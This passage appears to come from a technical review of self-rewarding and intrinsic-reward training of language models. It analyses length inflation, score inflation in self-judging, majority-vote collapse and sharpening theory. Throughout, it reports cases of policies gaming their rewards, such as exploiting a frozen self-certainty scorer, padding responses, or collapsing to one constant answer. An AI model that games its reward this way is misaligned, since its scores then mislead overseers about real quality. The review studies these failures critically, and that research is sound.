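where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser, compared with the reference model. The scores only decide which response wins, so a gap of a third of a point counts as much as a gap of four points. A slight but consistent preference for long responses can therefore shape every update, much as small differences can under GRPO.

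Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general prompts, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. The average response length rose from 1,092 to 1,552, then to 2,552 (probably characters, the usual unit for this benchmark). Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the higher win rate. Their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models. The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, so an overall decline in its judging doesn't explain the longer responses.

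The rubric may have contributed. It gives the first point for relevant information even if the response also contains irrelevant content, and it mentions extraneous information again only for the fifth point. So a response that covers more material can earn up to four points without any explicit penalty for padding.

Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes poor math results as a weakness of the approach, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead. Yuan and colleagues' run provides little evidence of how unattended training would turn out, because they used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop each round.

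### Length control and inflated scores

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applied a similar loop to Llama-3-8B-Instruct but selected pairs differently. The new selection rule treats responses with nearly the same score as equally good, then picks the shortest from the top tier as the winner and the longest from the bottom tier as the loser. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of the tiers as a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

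In an invented example, four responses receive these scores:

| Response | Score | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.5 | 1,700 |
| C | 4.0 | 2,900 |
| D | 3.8 | 1,200 |

Selecting by score alone pairs A with D, which teaches the model to write more. With $\rho=0.4$, the top tier starts at 4.4 and the bottom tier ends at 4.2. The winner is now B and the loser is C, which teaches the model to write less.

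The experiment tested this rule by repeating the fourth round with different settings. Responses averaged 2,064 characters after the third round. In the fourth, they grew to 2,212 without length control and shrank to 2,003 with $\rho=0.4$. The rule worked, but the 7% increase without it is too small to be the "length explosion" that the paper warns of, and far smaller than the 42% and 64% increases in Yuan and colleagues' two rounds. The increase may have been smaller because Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote about 1,900 characters per response before training.

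The other new element was a meta-judge. The same model compared pairs of its own written judgements, and DPO then trained it to produce judgements like the winners. This training raised the model's agreement with GPT-4 on responses from the original model, but also inflated its scores. The meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 97.7% of the time in the second. The average score for the original model's responses rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, although the model producing them had not changed.

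This score inflation is the closest parallel to a confidence reward that rises without better answers, but it may stall training rather than push the text toward filler. Scores near the top of a five-point scale often tie, and DPO can't learn from tied responses. Confidence scores rarely tie, so they can keep driving updates.

### Which way does a judge push length?

Later work shows that longer responses are common but not inevitable.

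*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on preferences from GPT-4o with DPO on preferences from a simple rule based on model size. Responses were about 200 characters longer with the GPT-4o preferences. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) found a bias towards shorter text instead. Its prompt asked for about 300 characters, but the judge chose the shorter text in 68% of the pairs, and the median output after DPO was 75 characters. Outputs were still far too short when the training data included only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters. The paper attributes this to a link between brevity and the colloquial style that the judge favoured.

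| Study | Judge | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The current policy | 1,092 to 2,552 in two rounds |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, uncontrolled round | The current policy | 2,064 to 2,212 characters |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | GPT-4o | About 200 characters longer than with the size rule |
| *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* | A language-model judge | Median of 75 characters, with about 300 requested |

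Only the runs in the first two rows are clear cases of a policy judging itself, and responses got longer in both. The other two rows show that whether responses get longer or shorter depends on the judge's preferences. Researchers can estimate the direction before training by counting how often the judge prefers the longer response.

Confidence rewards and written self-judgements can both lengthen responses, but probably with different material. A confidence reward can favour repetition, but a model that writes a judgement can mark repetition down, so a longer response has to look more thorough or complete to score better. This is an inference from how the two scores work, since these studies measured length but not what the added text contained.

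Theory is not much help here. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a training procedure with an "LLM-as-a-Judge" reward, but defines that reward as the summed log-probability of the response under the current policy, which is a confidence reward that favours short text. Guarantees for this reward don't apply to a model that writes out a verdict, where the observed bias has mostly been towards longer text.

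Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model, would not change the rankings if it raised every candidate's grade equally, since all the candidates in the loop come from the same policy. It could matter if the judge favours more predictable text, because the written grade would then partly work as a confidence reward. None of these experiments separates that effect from a preference for length or style.

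### What happens when the judge changes with the policy

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2026) ran the loop from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* for three rounds on questions from a safety dataset. GPT-5 graded the answers but took no part in the training. Qwen-2.5-7B's answer quality rose from 86.6% to 88.8%, then 89.8%, then 90.1%, with a smaller gain each round. Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 88.6% to 45.4%.

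The smaller model's judgements also got worse, agreeing with GPT-5 71.8% of the time before training and 44.4% afterwards. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 about 45.4% of the time at the end of training, because GPT-5 judged that share of the answers good. The two figures are so close that the model may have been approving nearly everything, which would fit the score inflation in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, but other mixtures of errors could produce the same agreement rate.

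Yang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other while independent measures stagnate or decline. Zhu and colleagues tested the evaluator's role directly. They flipped some of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, so that only 72.1% agreed with GPT-5, and made the same first update in two runs. By the third round, answer quality had fallen by another 12.8 points when the current policy kept grading, but by only 0.1 when a frozen judge graded instead. When initial agreement was 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 points with the current policy as judge and 6.0 with the frozen judge.

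Freezing the judge therefore limited the damage, whereas Zhao and colleagues' policy learned to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer. This may be because their policy had longer to find a weakness. It generated new responses at every update, and the exploit appeared at around update 100, while Zhu and colleagues' policies generated new responses in only three rounds. A frozen judge might also fail in a longer run. For the same reason, the absence of repeated-character outputs in these few-round experiments is weak evidence that written judgement prevents them.

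### Giving every item the same label

A model can also judge a whole dataset before any training takes place. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a pretrained model unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searched for a set of true-or-false labels to fine-tune it on. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that the model can predict from one another:

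$$\mathcal P(D)=\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label for claim $x_i$, and $D$ is the whole labelled set. Each term measures how well the model predicts one label given the others.

Labelling everything "True" can score very well on this measure, because a language model assigns high probability to another "True" after a long run of them, just as it does with other repeated text.

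ICM guards against this with simple rules of logic. If A is better than B, then B can't be better than A. The full score subtracts the number of contradictions, $\mathcal I(D)$:

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal P(D)-\mathcal I(D)$$

Subtracting a penalty for contradictions may not be enough to rule out constant labels, as an invented example shows. Take 50 pairs of responses, each compared in both orders, which makes 100 claims. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 when all the labels are "True" and 0.85 when all of them are correct. $\mathcal P$ is then −5.1 for the constant labels and −16.3 for the correct ones. The constant labels contradict each other in all 50 pairs, and the formula counts each contradiction twice, for a penalty of 100. With $\alpha=50$, Wen and colleagues' starting value, the constant labels still score much higher, at −356 compared with −813 for the correct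 ones.

Wen and colleagues found that maximising this score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. When two labels conflict, it tries the permitted combinations and keeps the one that scores best. For a comparison and its reverse, the permitted combinations are True–False and False–True, which rules out giving every example the same label. The search keeps every change that raises the score, and over time becomes less likely to accept one that lowers it.

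Without the logical checks, the same-label solution "almost always" appeared on Alpaca, the set of response comparisons, but rarely on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The checks on TruthfulQA are weaker. They prohibit two different answers from both being true, which rules out labeling everything "True" but still allows labeling everything "False". The model's own grasp of which claims are true must be the main thing preventing the same-label solution there.

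With the checks in place, models fine-tuned on ICM labels came close to those trained on correct labels (77.0% against 78.1% at judging GSM8K solutions, and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA). The researchers also used ICM to train a reward model from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes. A separate Claude 4 Opus reward model scored this assistant about the same overall as one trained using human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and code.

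*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such results. It treats coherence as a way to prevent overfitting, and the pretrained model as the best available guide to which behaviours belong together. But labels can be coherent and still follow the wrong rule. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favoured mentioning the sun.

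*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested the wider family of methods that includes ICM. Adding a sycophancy feature to GSM8K lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while adding a punctuation feature usually lowered it by less than 5. On a set of online comments, nearly all methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Logical checks don't prevent this, since labels that track the wrong feature can vary from item to item without contradicting each other.

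### A model that checks its own arithmetic

A model should judge its own answers more reliably when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 37, (8 × 5) − 3 is a solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression, then judged whether it was valid in response to a second prompt.

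The paper is unclear about where the reward came from. The researchers write that they used a ground-truth scoring function "for reward score computation", which could mean that a program graded every run. But they also describe the "Self-Verify Reward" as the proxy used during training and measure how often it was accurate, which would be pointless if the program had supplied the reward. The program most likely measured progress, and supplied the reward only in a separate comparison run.

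Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5. He et al. interpret this as the policy trying to exploit the verifier and then learning to solve the puzzles. The recovery alone is poor evidence that the verifier was checking well, because the share of correct expressions was rising, and a verifier that always output "True" would have a reward accuracy equal to that share.

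The rise, which continued through the dip, is better evidence. A verifier that approved everything would have produced no updates under GRPO, so this one must have separated right answers from wrong ones at least some of the time. Both models also reached higher validation accuracy than under a log-probability reward.

He et al. class this method as an external reward, arguing that an arithmetic checker stays reliable however sophisticated the outputs become. That is true of a program that evaluates the expression, but here a language model gave the verdict, and the verdict's quality depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The 1.7B base model learned successfully with only one of two verification prompts. The prompt that worked told the model not to look for its own solution, and to reject anything missing or not written as arithmetic before doing the other checks. Those instructions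 may have prevented easy exploits or just kept the base model on task. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both prompts, rising from just above 60% accuracy to over 80%.

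## Why does the reward keep rising while accuracy falls?

Training can raise an intrinsic reward on every prompt, but it raises accuracy only where the policy already favors the right answer. The usual explanation for this split is called sharpening. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) defines sharpening as any process that tilts a base model toward responses it scores as more certain. Sharpening adds no outside information, so any gain in accuracy must come from knowledge that the model already has but that often doesn't appear in its samples.

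Sharpening explains well the early gains and why they level off, but it does not explain why accuracy would fall to zero. Read literally, the main theorem behind it rules out such a fall in most cases.

### One exact step under a majority vote

Take a single prompt, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives its most common answer. The majority-vote reward $r$ is 1 for responses with that answer and 0 for the rest. He and colleagues work out which policy would result if the label stayed fixed and the optimiser solved the KL-penalised objective completely, with the penalty measured from the current policy $\pi_k$. The standard solution multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales:

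$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Adding up the responses that give the majority answer yields its new probability $p^*$, which is easiest to read as odds:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each exact step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If this factor is 1.5 and the majority answer starts at a probability of 0.40, its odds rise from 0.67 to 1, 1.5 and 2.25 over three steps. The last column below is for a prompt where the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.30.

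| Exact steps | Majority answer | Correct answer, if it is the majority | Correct answer, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

The average reward equals $p$, so it follows the same path whether or not the majority answer is right.

Over a whole dataset, accuracy always ends up at the share of prompts on which the initial majority was right. A policy with these probabilities rises from 36% accuracy to 60% if that share is 60%, and falls from 32% to 20% if it is 20%. Accuracy can also rise and then decline mildly, when the policy sharpens sooner on prompts where the majority is right than on those where it is wrong. For most models on most datasets, the final accuracy is well above zero.

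### What the convergence theorem proves

He and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about repeated training. They assume that the majority answer to a prompt never changes and that its probability $p$ increases at every step. They conclude that $p$ converges geometrically to 1, so that the remaining probability, $1-p$, eventually shrinks by a constant ratio per step, which they state as $e^{-1/\beta}$. In the limit, the policy produces only responses with the initial majority answer, in the same relative proportions as the reference model did.

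A value can rise at every step and still level off short of its maximum. For example, the sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on increases forever without passing 0.60. A real update moves only part of the way to the exact solution, so the exact step sets an upper limit on the growth but doesn't guarantee a minimum.

The proof in the appendix quietly uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. With that, $p$ does converge to 1. If each update covers a fraction $\eta$, the ratio approaches

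$$1-\eta\,\big(1-e^{-1/\beta}\big)$$

and this equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only when $\eta=1$, meaning that every single update solves the objective completely. The appendix also prints this limiting ratio as a bound on every step, which is too strong. In the table above, the first exact step takes $1-p$ from 0.60 to 0.50, a ratio of 0.83, but the printed bound would require 0.67 or less. Convergence survives the slip, because the ratio still stays below 1 and tends to 0.67 as $p$ approaches 1.

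A larger gap is that the derivation measures the KL penalty from the current policy, while the paper's starting objective measures it from a frozen reference model. In the derivation, the factor of 1.5 therefore applies again at every step. With a frozen reference and a fixed label, it would apply only once, and $p$ in the example would settle at 0.50. In practice this hardly matters, because developers use such small penalties. At $\beta=0.005$ the factor is $e^{200}$, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶, and the optimal $p$ is indistinguishable from 1 either way.

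He et al. also tested the prediction experimentally by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 50 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at step 10, 91.1% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50. The other three followed a similar course.

This is good evidence that a policy trained on one problem converges on its initial majority answer. It also tests the stated rate. Between steps 20 and 50, $1-p$ shrank by an average of 8% to 12% per step across the four problems. For $e^{-1/\beta}$ to give that ratio, $\beta$ would have to be between 8 and 13, over a thousand times larger than the 0.005 that the same researchers used when they tested a KL penalty. The speed must depend mainly on the learning rate and on how far one gradient update can move the policy, neither of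 which the theorem models.

### Why a fixed majority cannot explain the collapse

If the majority answer to every prompt stays the same, so does label accuracy (the share of prompts whose majority answer is right). Reward accuracy can't drop below label accuracy, since every reward is correct on a prompt with a correct label. A run that starts with 30% of its labels right would therefore always have a reward accuracy of at least 30%.

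But when He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the DAPO problems with a majority-vote reward, reward accuracy fell to nearly zero. By then almost every label must have been wrong, including those that had been right at the start.

The assumption also fails when training goes better than it allows. He et al. compared models trained with TTRL against votes among 1,024 responses from the same models before training. Under the theorem, a trained model should do no better than the untrained model's vote.

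| Model | Majority vote before training | Average single response after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Both models passed the ceiling by more than ten points, so on a fair number of questions the majority must have switched from a wrong answer to the right one. (The paper gives the benchmark as AIME 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the 40.2% that Zuo and colleagues reported there for the 7B model, so the figures may belong to another test. The comparison within the table holds either way.)

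The text of collapsed responses doesn't fit the sharpening explanation either. A sharpened policy should keep the original mix of responses that lead to the majority answer, and most of those would be ordinary derivations. Shafayat and colleagues' model instead ended up printing a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1, which it would very rarely have done before training.

The theorem leaves out the effect of shared weights, which could also explain how answer collapse spreads from one prompt to another. A response pattern that earns reward on many prompts receives many times more reinforcement than the right answer to any one of them. The pattern could be an answer the model gives to many prompts if the reward is a majority vote, or filler or a template if the reward is confidence.

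One experiment in the paper fits this explanation better than the paper's own. To test whether a fixed reward leads to the predicted optimum, He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the labels by majority vote, and made 1,024 small updates from those same responses. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, which they take as confirmation. But accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero, and learning a fixed set of labels, many of them presumably right, would not cause that.

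The update counts are also evidence of interference between prompts. With mini-batches of one, each prompt appears to have supplied only one of the 1,024 updates. The four problems trained in isolation each took dozens of updates to reach near-unanimous answers. So most of the change in the policy's answer to any given prompt probably came from updates on other prompts.

Outdated responses probably made things worse, since they came from a policy up to 1,023 updates old. Shafayat and colleagues' run with saved labels was more stable, and its policy generated fresh responses throughout.

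### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

He et al. ran a separate experiment to test whether early gains come from correcting wrong answers or from strengthening existing ones. They picked 25 MATH500 problems at random and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 epochs, with eight rollouts per update. They used length-normalised log-probability as the reward and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, as the optimiser. During training they tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives by always taking the most probable next token.

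On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. On the other three, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once, for a net gain of one correct answer.

The effect of training on each problem depended on which rollouts scored highest. In the two problems that training corrected, the highest-scoring rollout was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong. In the one problem where the answer went from right to wrong, the highest-scoring rollout alternated between correct and incorrect.

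The net gain of one in 25 counts only changes in greedy answers, so it misses most of the improvement on benchmarks. If the policy's share of correct samples on a problem rises from 40% to 100%, its greedy answer may never change, but a benchmark score averaged over 32 sampled responses would rise by 60 points on that problem. Training can therefore raise measured accuracy substantially by making already correct answers more likely, without correcting any greedy answers.

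In a follow-up, He et al. tested whether training on one problem affects others. They chose six problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong, trained a separate copy of the model on each, and tested each copy on two problems outside the training set. The model answered both problems wrongly before training and correctly afterward, even though the reward had reinforced wrong answers throughout training.

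The same thing happened on a slightly larger scale with 32 DAPO problems, chosen because the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them. After step 100, none of the training labels was correct, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

The answers can't have carried over, so the transfer presumably came from something more general, such as reaching a conclusion within the token limit or sampling fewer unlikely tokens in the middle of a calculation.

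The six-problem result looks stronger than it is because its two test problems are the same two that switched from wrong to right in the 25-problem experiment. The model may have been close to solving them already, so any mild push toward confidence might have been enough. The researchers did not report a matching test on problems that the model initially got right, where harm would have shown up. The experiment is good evidence that updates affect other prompts, but much weaker evidence that they usually help. In a long training run over thousands of problems, the same mechanism could spread harmful behavior just as easily.

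### Do confidence rewards sharpen the policy too?

He and colleagues extend their argument to most confidence rewards in a proof sketch, but exclude self-certainty, because a very improbable response can also score highly on it. Zhang and colleagues take a different route and argue that three confidence rewards all reduce the policy's entropy. They rely on a result for a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable logit $\theta_a$ for every possible choice $a$ in every situation. To a first approximation, one update changes the entropy $H$ by

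$$\Delta H\approx-\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta\theta_a\big)$$

If the update mostly raises the logits of choices that are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Their three propositions are:

- **Negative token entropy.** The expected reward is by definition minus the policy's average entropy, so maximising one is the same as minimising the other.
- **Self-certainty.** For a tabular policy, gradient ascent on self-certainty raises the logits of likely choices most, and entropy falls.
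- **Length-normalised log-probability.** Entropy falls for a tabular policy trained by natural policy gradient, a method that changes each logit in proportion to its advantage.

None of the three proofs fully applies to the training runs. The claim about negative token entropy is true of the objective, but GRPO treats the reward as a constant when it computes an update, even though the reward depends on the weights.

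The self-certainty proof has a similar problem. It differentiates the self-certainty score directly, which gives the gradient of the direct loss that Zhao and colleagues found to collapse, rather than the gradient GRPO uses. The proof also treats a whole response as a single choice, so every response to a prompt would have the same self-certainty and GRPO would make no update.

For length-normalised log-probability, the proof needs the score to rise with a response's total log-probability. Zhang and colleagues assert that it does without showing it. The earlier example of padded text showed that this can fail when responses differ in length, and the policy's entropy can then rise. Suppose a policy gives a one-token answer half the time, and otherwise gives one of 100 equally likely 20-token responses.

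| Response | Probability | Log-probability | Length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one-token answer | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Each 20-token response | 0.005 | −5.30 | −0.26 |

The long responses get a higher reward than the short one, although each is a hundred times less likely. Moving probability toward them spreads it over more responses, so the policy's entropy over whole responses rises while its average entropy per token falls.

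Entropy per token fell steadily in the runs that Zhang and colleagues report, with nearly the same curve for all three rewards. This is the direction the propositions predicted, even though their proofs have gaps.

The example also shows a limit on the idea that intrinsic rewards amplify what a model already prefers. If the reward is the summed log-probability under a frozen base model, the exact solution is

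$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Raising every response's probability to the same power above 1 makes likely responses likelier without changing their order, but dividing each response's log-probability by its length can change the order. Training a policy on this length-normalised score may therefore make the model's likely tokens even likelier while reversing which complete responses are more likely.

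Lower entropy does not always mean higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite an empirical formula from training on known answers, $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, in which performance $R$ improves as entropy $H$ falls. In most of their runs without answer keys, entropy kept falling after accuracy had started to decline. A confidence reward can rise as the policy becomes more certain of wrong answers, because there is no answer key to direct probability toward correct ones.

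### When does sharpening help?

Huang and colleagues study sharpening in a simpler setting, where the reward is a response's summed log-probability under a frozen base model. They call a model sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it puts most of its probability on the base model's most likely response. Their guarantees that a model will become sharpened depend on several conditions.

The base model must already produce its most likely response reasonably often, a condition called coverage. Coverage is measured by the average of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely response. If that response always has a probability of 0.01, the average is 100. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and checks their likelihood needs a number of samples proportional to this average. Long derivations would make the average very large. At a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁰,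 like that of the 200-token solution in the earlier example, it would be 2.5 × 10¹⁹. The paper therefore also covers a weaker goal, in which any response with a nearly maximal log-probability is acceptable. It also proves that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes avoid the need for coverage.

Reinforcement learning requires a margin $\gamma$: the most likely response must be at least $1+\gamma$ times as probable as any other. The number of samples that is enough for the guarantee grows with $1/\gamma^2$, because the reward barely distinguishes two responses that are nearly tied. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples doesn't require a margin, because it depends only on which response scores highest.

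**Realizability.** The network must be able to represent the sharpened distribution in the first place.

None of these conditions concerns correctness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they separately assume the most likely responses are also good ones, and they test this assumption. Across seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 responses per question and kept the most likely one. This often gave better accuracy than greedy decoding. On MATH, correct responses from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved performance.

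These results support modest sharpening. The 50 candidates are all ordinary responses from the base model, so the selected one can't be far from normal text. Longer optimisation searches much more widely, and the response with the highest summed log-probability may well be a bare answer with no reasoning. A likelihood score that helps choose among 50 samples can therefore be a poor guide to correctness at the optimum. The relationship between likelihood and correctness can also change during a run if the scorer is updated along with the policy.

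### Are the early gains mostly formatting?

A rival explanation for the early rise is that the policy learns to present answers it could already find. Zhang and colleagues argue for this using MATH500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B trained on self-certainty, which they sort by correctness and format.

| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format |
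|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 |

Measured accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 steps because 28 more responses were both right and properly formatted. The total number of right answers barely changed, so formatting accounts for the whole gain for this model. It does not explain the later decline, since nearly every response was already well formatted by step 20.

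Much of the Qwen3 models' improvement probably came from finishing more answers within the 3,072 tokens that Zhang and colleagues allowed on MATH500. Under the negative-entropy reward, Qwen3-1.7B's MATH500 accuracy rose from 58.7% to 74.8% in 40 steps. On GSM8K, whose problems are easier and take fewer tokens to solve, its accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 85.7%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which could already follow the format, got worse on MATH500 from the first checkpoint onward under all three rewards.

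Other evidence suggests that formatting is not the whole explanation. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned 7B model, their entropy reward beat a format-only control by about five points on MATH500. Formatting also doesn't easily explain the TTRL models that surpassed their own earlier majority vote, because a vote among 1,024 responses should already discount most responses without a readable answer.

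Zhang and colleagues attribute the size of the early gain to a model's initial entropy. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture with self-certainty as the reward. The mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved, while those at 0.436 and 0.377 hardly did. However, the experiment can't separate entropy from formatting, because adding more of the instruction-tuned model lowers entropy and should also improve formatting. A mixture with low entropy would therefore have less to gain under either explanation.

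He et al. argue that entropy doesn't predict how stably a model trains on intrinsic rewards. Qwen2.5-1.5B had higher initial entropy than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but it collapsed under majority voting while the distilled model kept a reward accuracy above 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B likewise started with higher entropy than a fine-tuned version of the same model and collapsed sooner. They conclude that sharpening causes entropy to fall, but that this fall doesn't determine whether sharpening helps.

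The objection is right about collapse, but the claim about early gains mostly holds because the two groups measured different things. A base model with high entropy and poor formatting can improve the most in the first 20 steps, but it may also be the least reliable at keeping its answers relevant to the prompt once those gains run out.

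## How quickly does collapse come, and what changes its timing?

Benchmark accuracy can peak within 20 training steps, while complete breakdown takes anywhere from under 20 steps to about 1,000. The range is wide partly because papers measure the time to different events and use steps of different sizes. The rest of the variation comes mainly from the starting model, the number of different problems in the training set, and the number of weight updates per step. The KL penalty changes the timing only a little at the strengths researchers have tried.

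### Peak, decline and collapse

In a typical run, accuracy peaks and then declines, and the model collapses only later, if at all. The decline can last a long time. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on self-certainty, its MATH500 accuracy peaked at step 20 and had fallen below its starting value by step 40. The model still hadn't collapsed at step 80, when it solved 85.7% of GSM8K problems, slightly more than before training.

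The table below gives the main timings, with the approximate number of responses the policy had generated by then in brackets.

| Study and model | Data and reward | Responses per step | Accuracy peak | Later in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH, self-certainty | 1,024 | Step 20 (20,000) | Below starting MATH500 accuracy at step 60 (61,000) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH, length-normalised log-probability | 1,024 | None recorded | Collapse by step 20 (20,000) |
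| Jin and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Programming, negative entropy | 1,024 | Step 30 (31,000) | Length collapse by step 100 (102,000) |
| Jin and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Programming, length-normalised log-probability | 1,024 | Step 50 (51,000) | Length collapse by step 100 (102,000) |
| He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | DAPO, majority vote | 512 | Not given | Collapse by step 40 (20,000) |
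| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | DAPO, majority vote | 512 | Not given | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 (102,000) |
| He and colleagues, most stable settings | DAPO, majority vote | Probably 512 | Not given | Collapse around step 1,000 (512,000) |
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO, majority vote | 512 | Steps 400–600 (205,000–307,000) | The same answer to every prompt by step 1,200 (614,000) |
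| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH, self-certainty | 896 | Early, then level | No decline by step 117 (105,000) |

Collapse times vary almost as much when measured in responses as when measured in steps. Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed after about as many responses as Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B took to reach its peak, and the most stable run by He and colleagues lasted 25 times as long.

The two collapses in the middle of the table happened before the policy had trained on any problem twice. At 64 problems per step, Llama-3.1-8B had trained on about 2,600 of the 17,000 DAPO problems by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 12,800 by step 200. Repeatedly reinforcing the same wrong answer to the same question can't explain either collapse, so the damage must have spread from one problem to another through the shared weights.

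The reported peaks are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy every 20 steps, so a peak at step 20 could have occurred anywhere from step 1 to step 39. Jin and colleagues tested their checkpoints on 279 programming problems with four responses each, which gives a standard error of at least one percentage point at these accuracies. Their peaks of 16.6% for negative entropy and 15.1% for log-probability are close enough that their order and the 20-step gap between them could be due to chance.

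The peak also depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on negative entropy and tested each checkpoint on three sets of problems:

| Training step | AIME 2025 | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.3% | 59.1% |
| 20 | 61.5% | 91.7% | 72.2% |
| 40 | 42.3% | 92.1% | 72.3% |
| 60 | 38.5% | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| 80 | 30.8% | 89.8% | 78.8% |

By step 60, this model had reached its best MATH500 score, but its AIME score had fallen well below its starting point. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/26, so the model went from 16 solved problems at step 20 to 8 at step 80. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to dismiss easily.

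A likely reason is the token limit at test time, which was 3,072 for MATH500 but 20,480 for AIME. Under the short limit, a model can score higher by finishing more answers, which can hide a loss of reasoning. The longer limit removes most of that benefit. Researchers who monitor only an easier benchmark with a tight limit could therefore date the decline dozens of steps too late.

### Two stable passes over a small dataset

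Zhao and colleagues' two passes with Intuitor were stable, but they lasted only about 117 steps. Joarder and colleagues saw collapse in 340-step runs, which generated about 300,000 responses, nearly three times as many as the Intuitor passes. The results can both be right, because Zhao and colleagues stopped training much earlier.

Zhang and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Intuitor's, because the two setups, as reported, were nearly identical. Their model's MATH500 accuracy peaked at step 20, then fell to 49.6% at step 60 and 45.4% at step 80. Zhao and colleagues' Intuitor model scored 61.2% at the end of its single pass through the training data, at about step 58.

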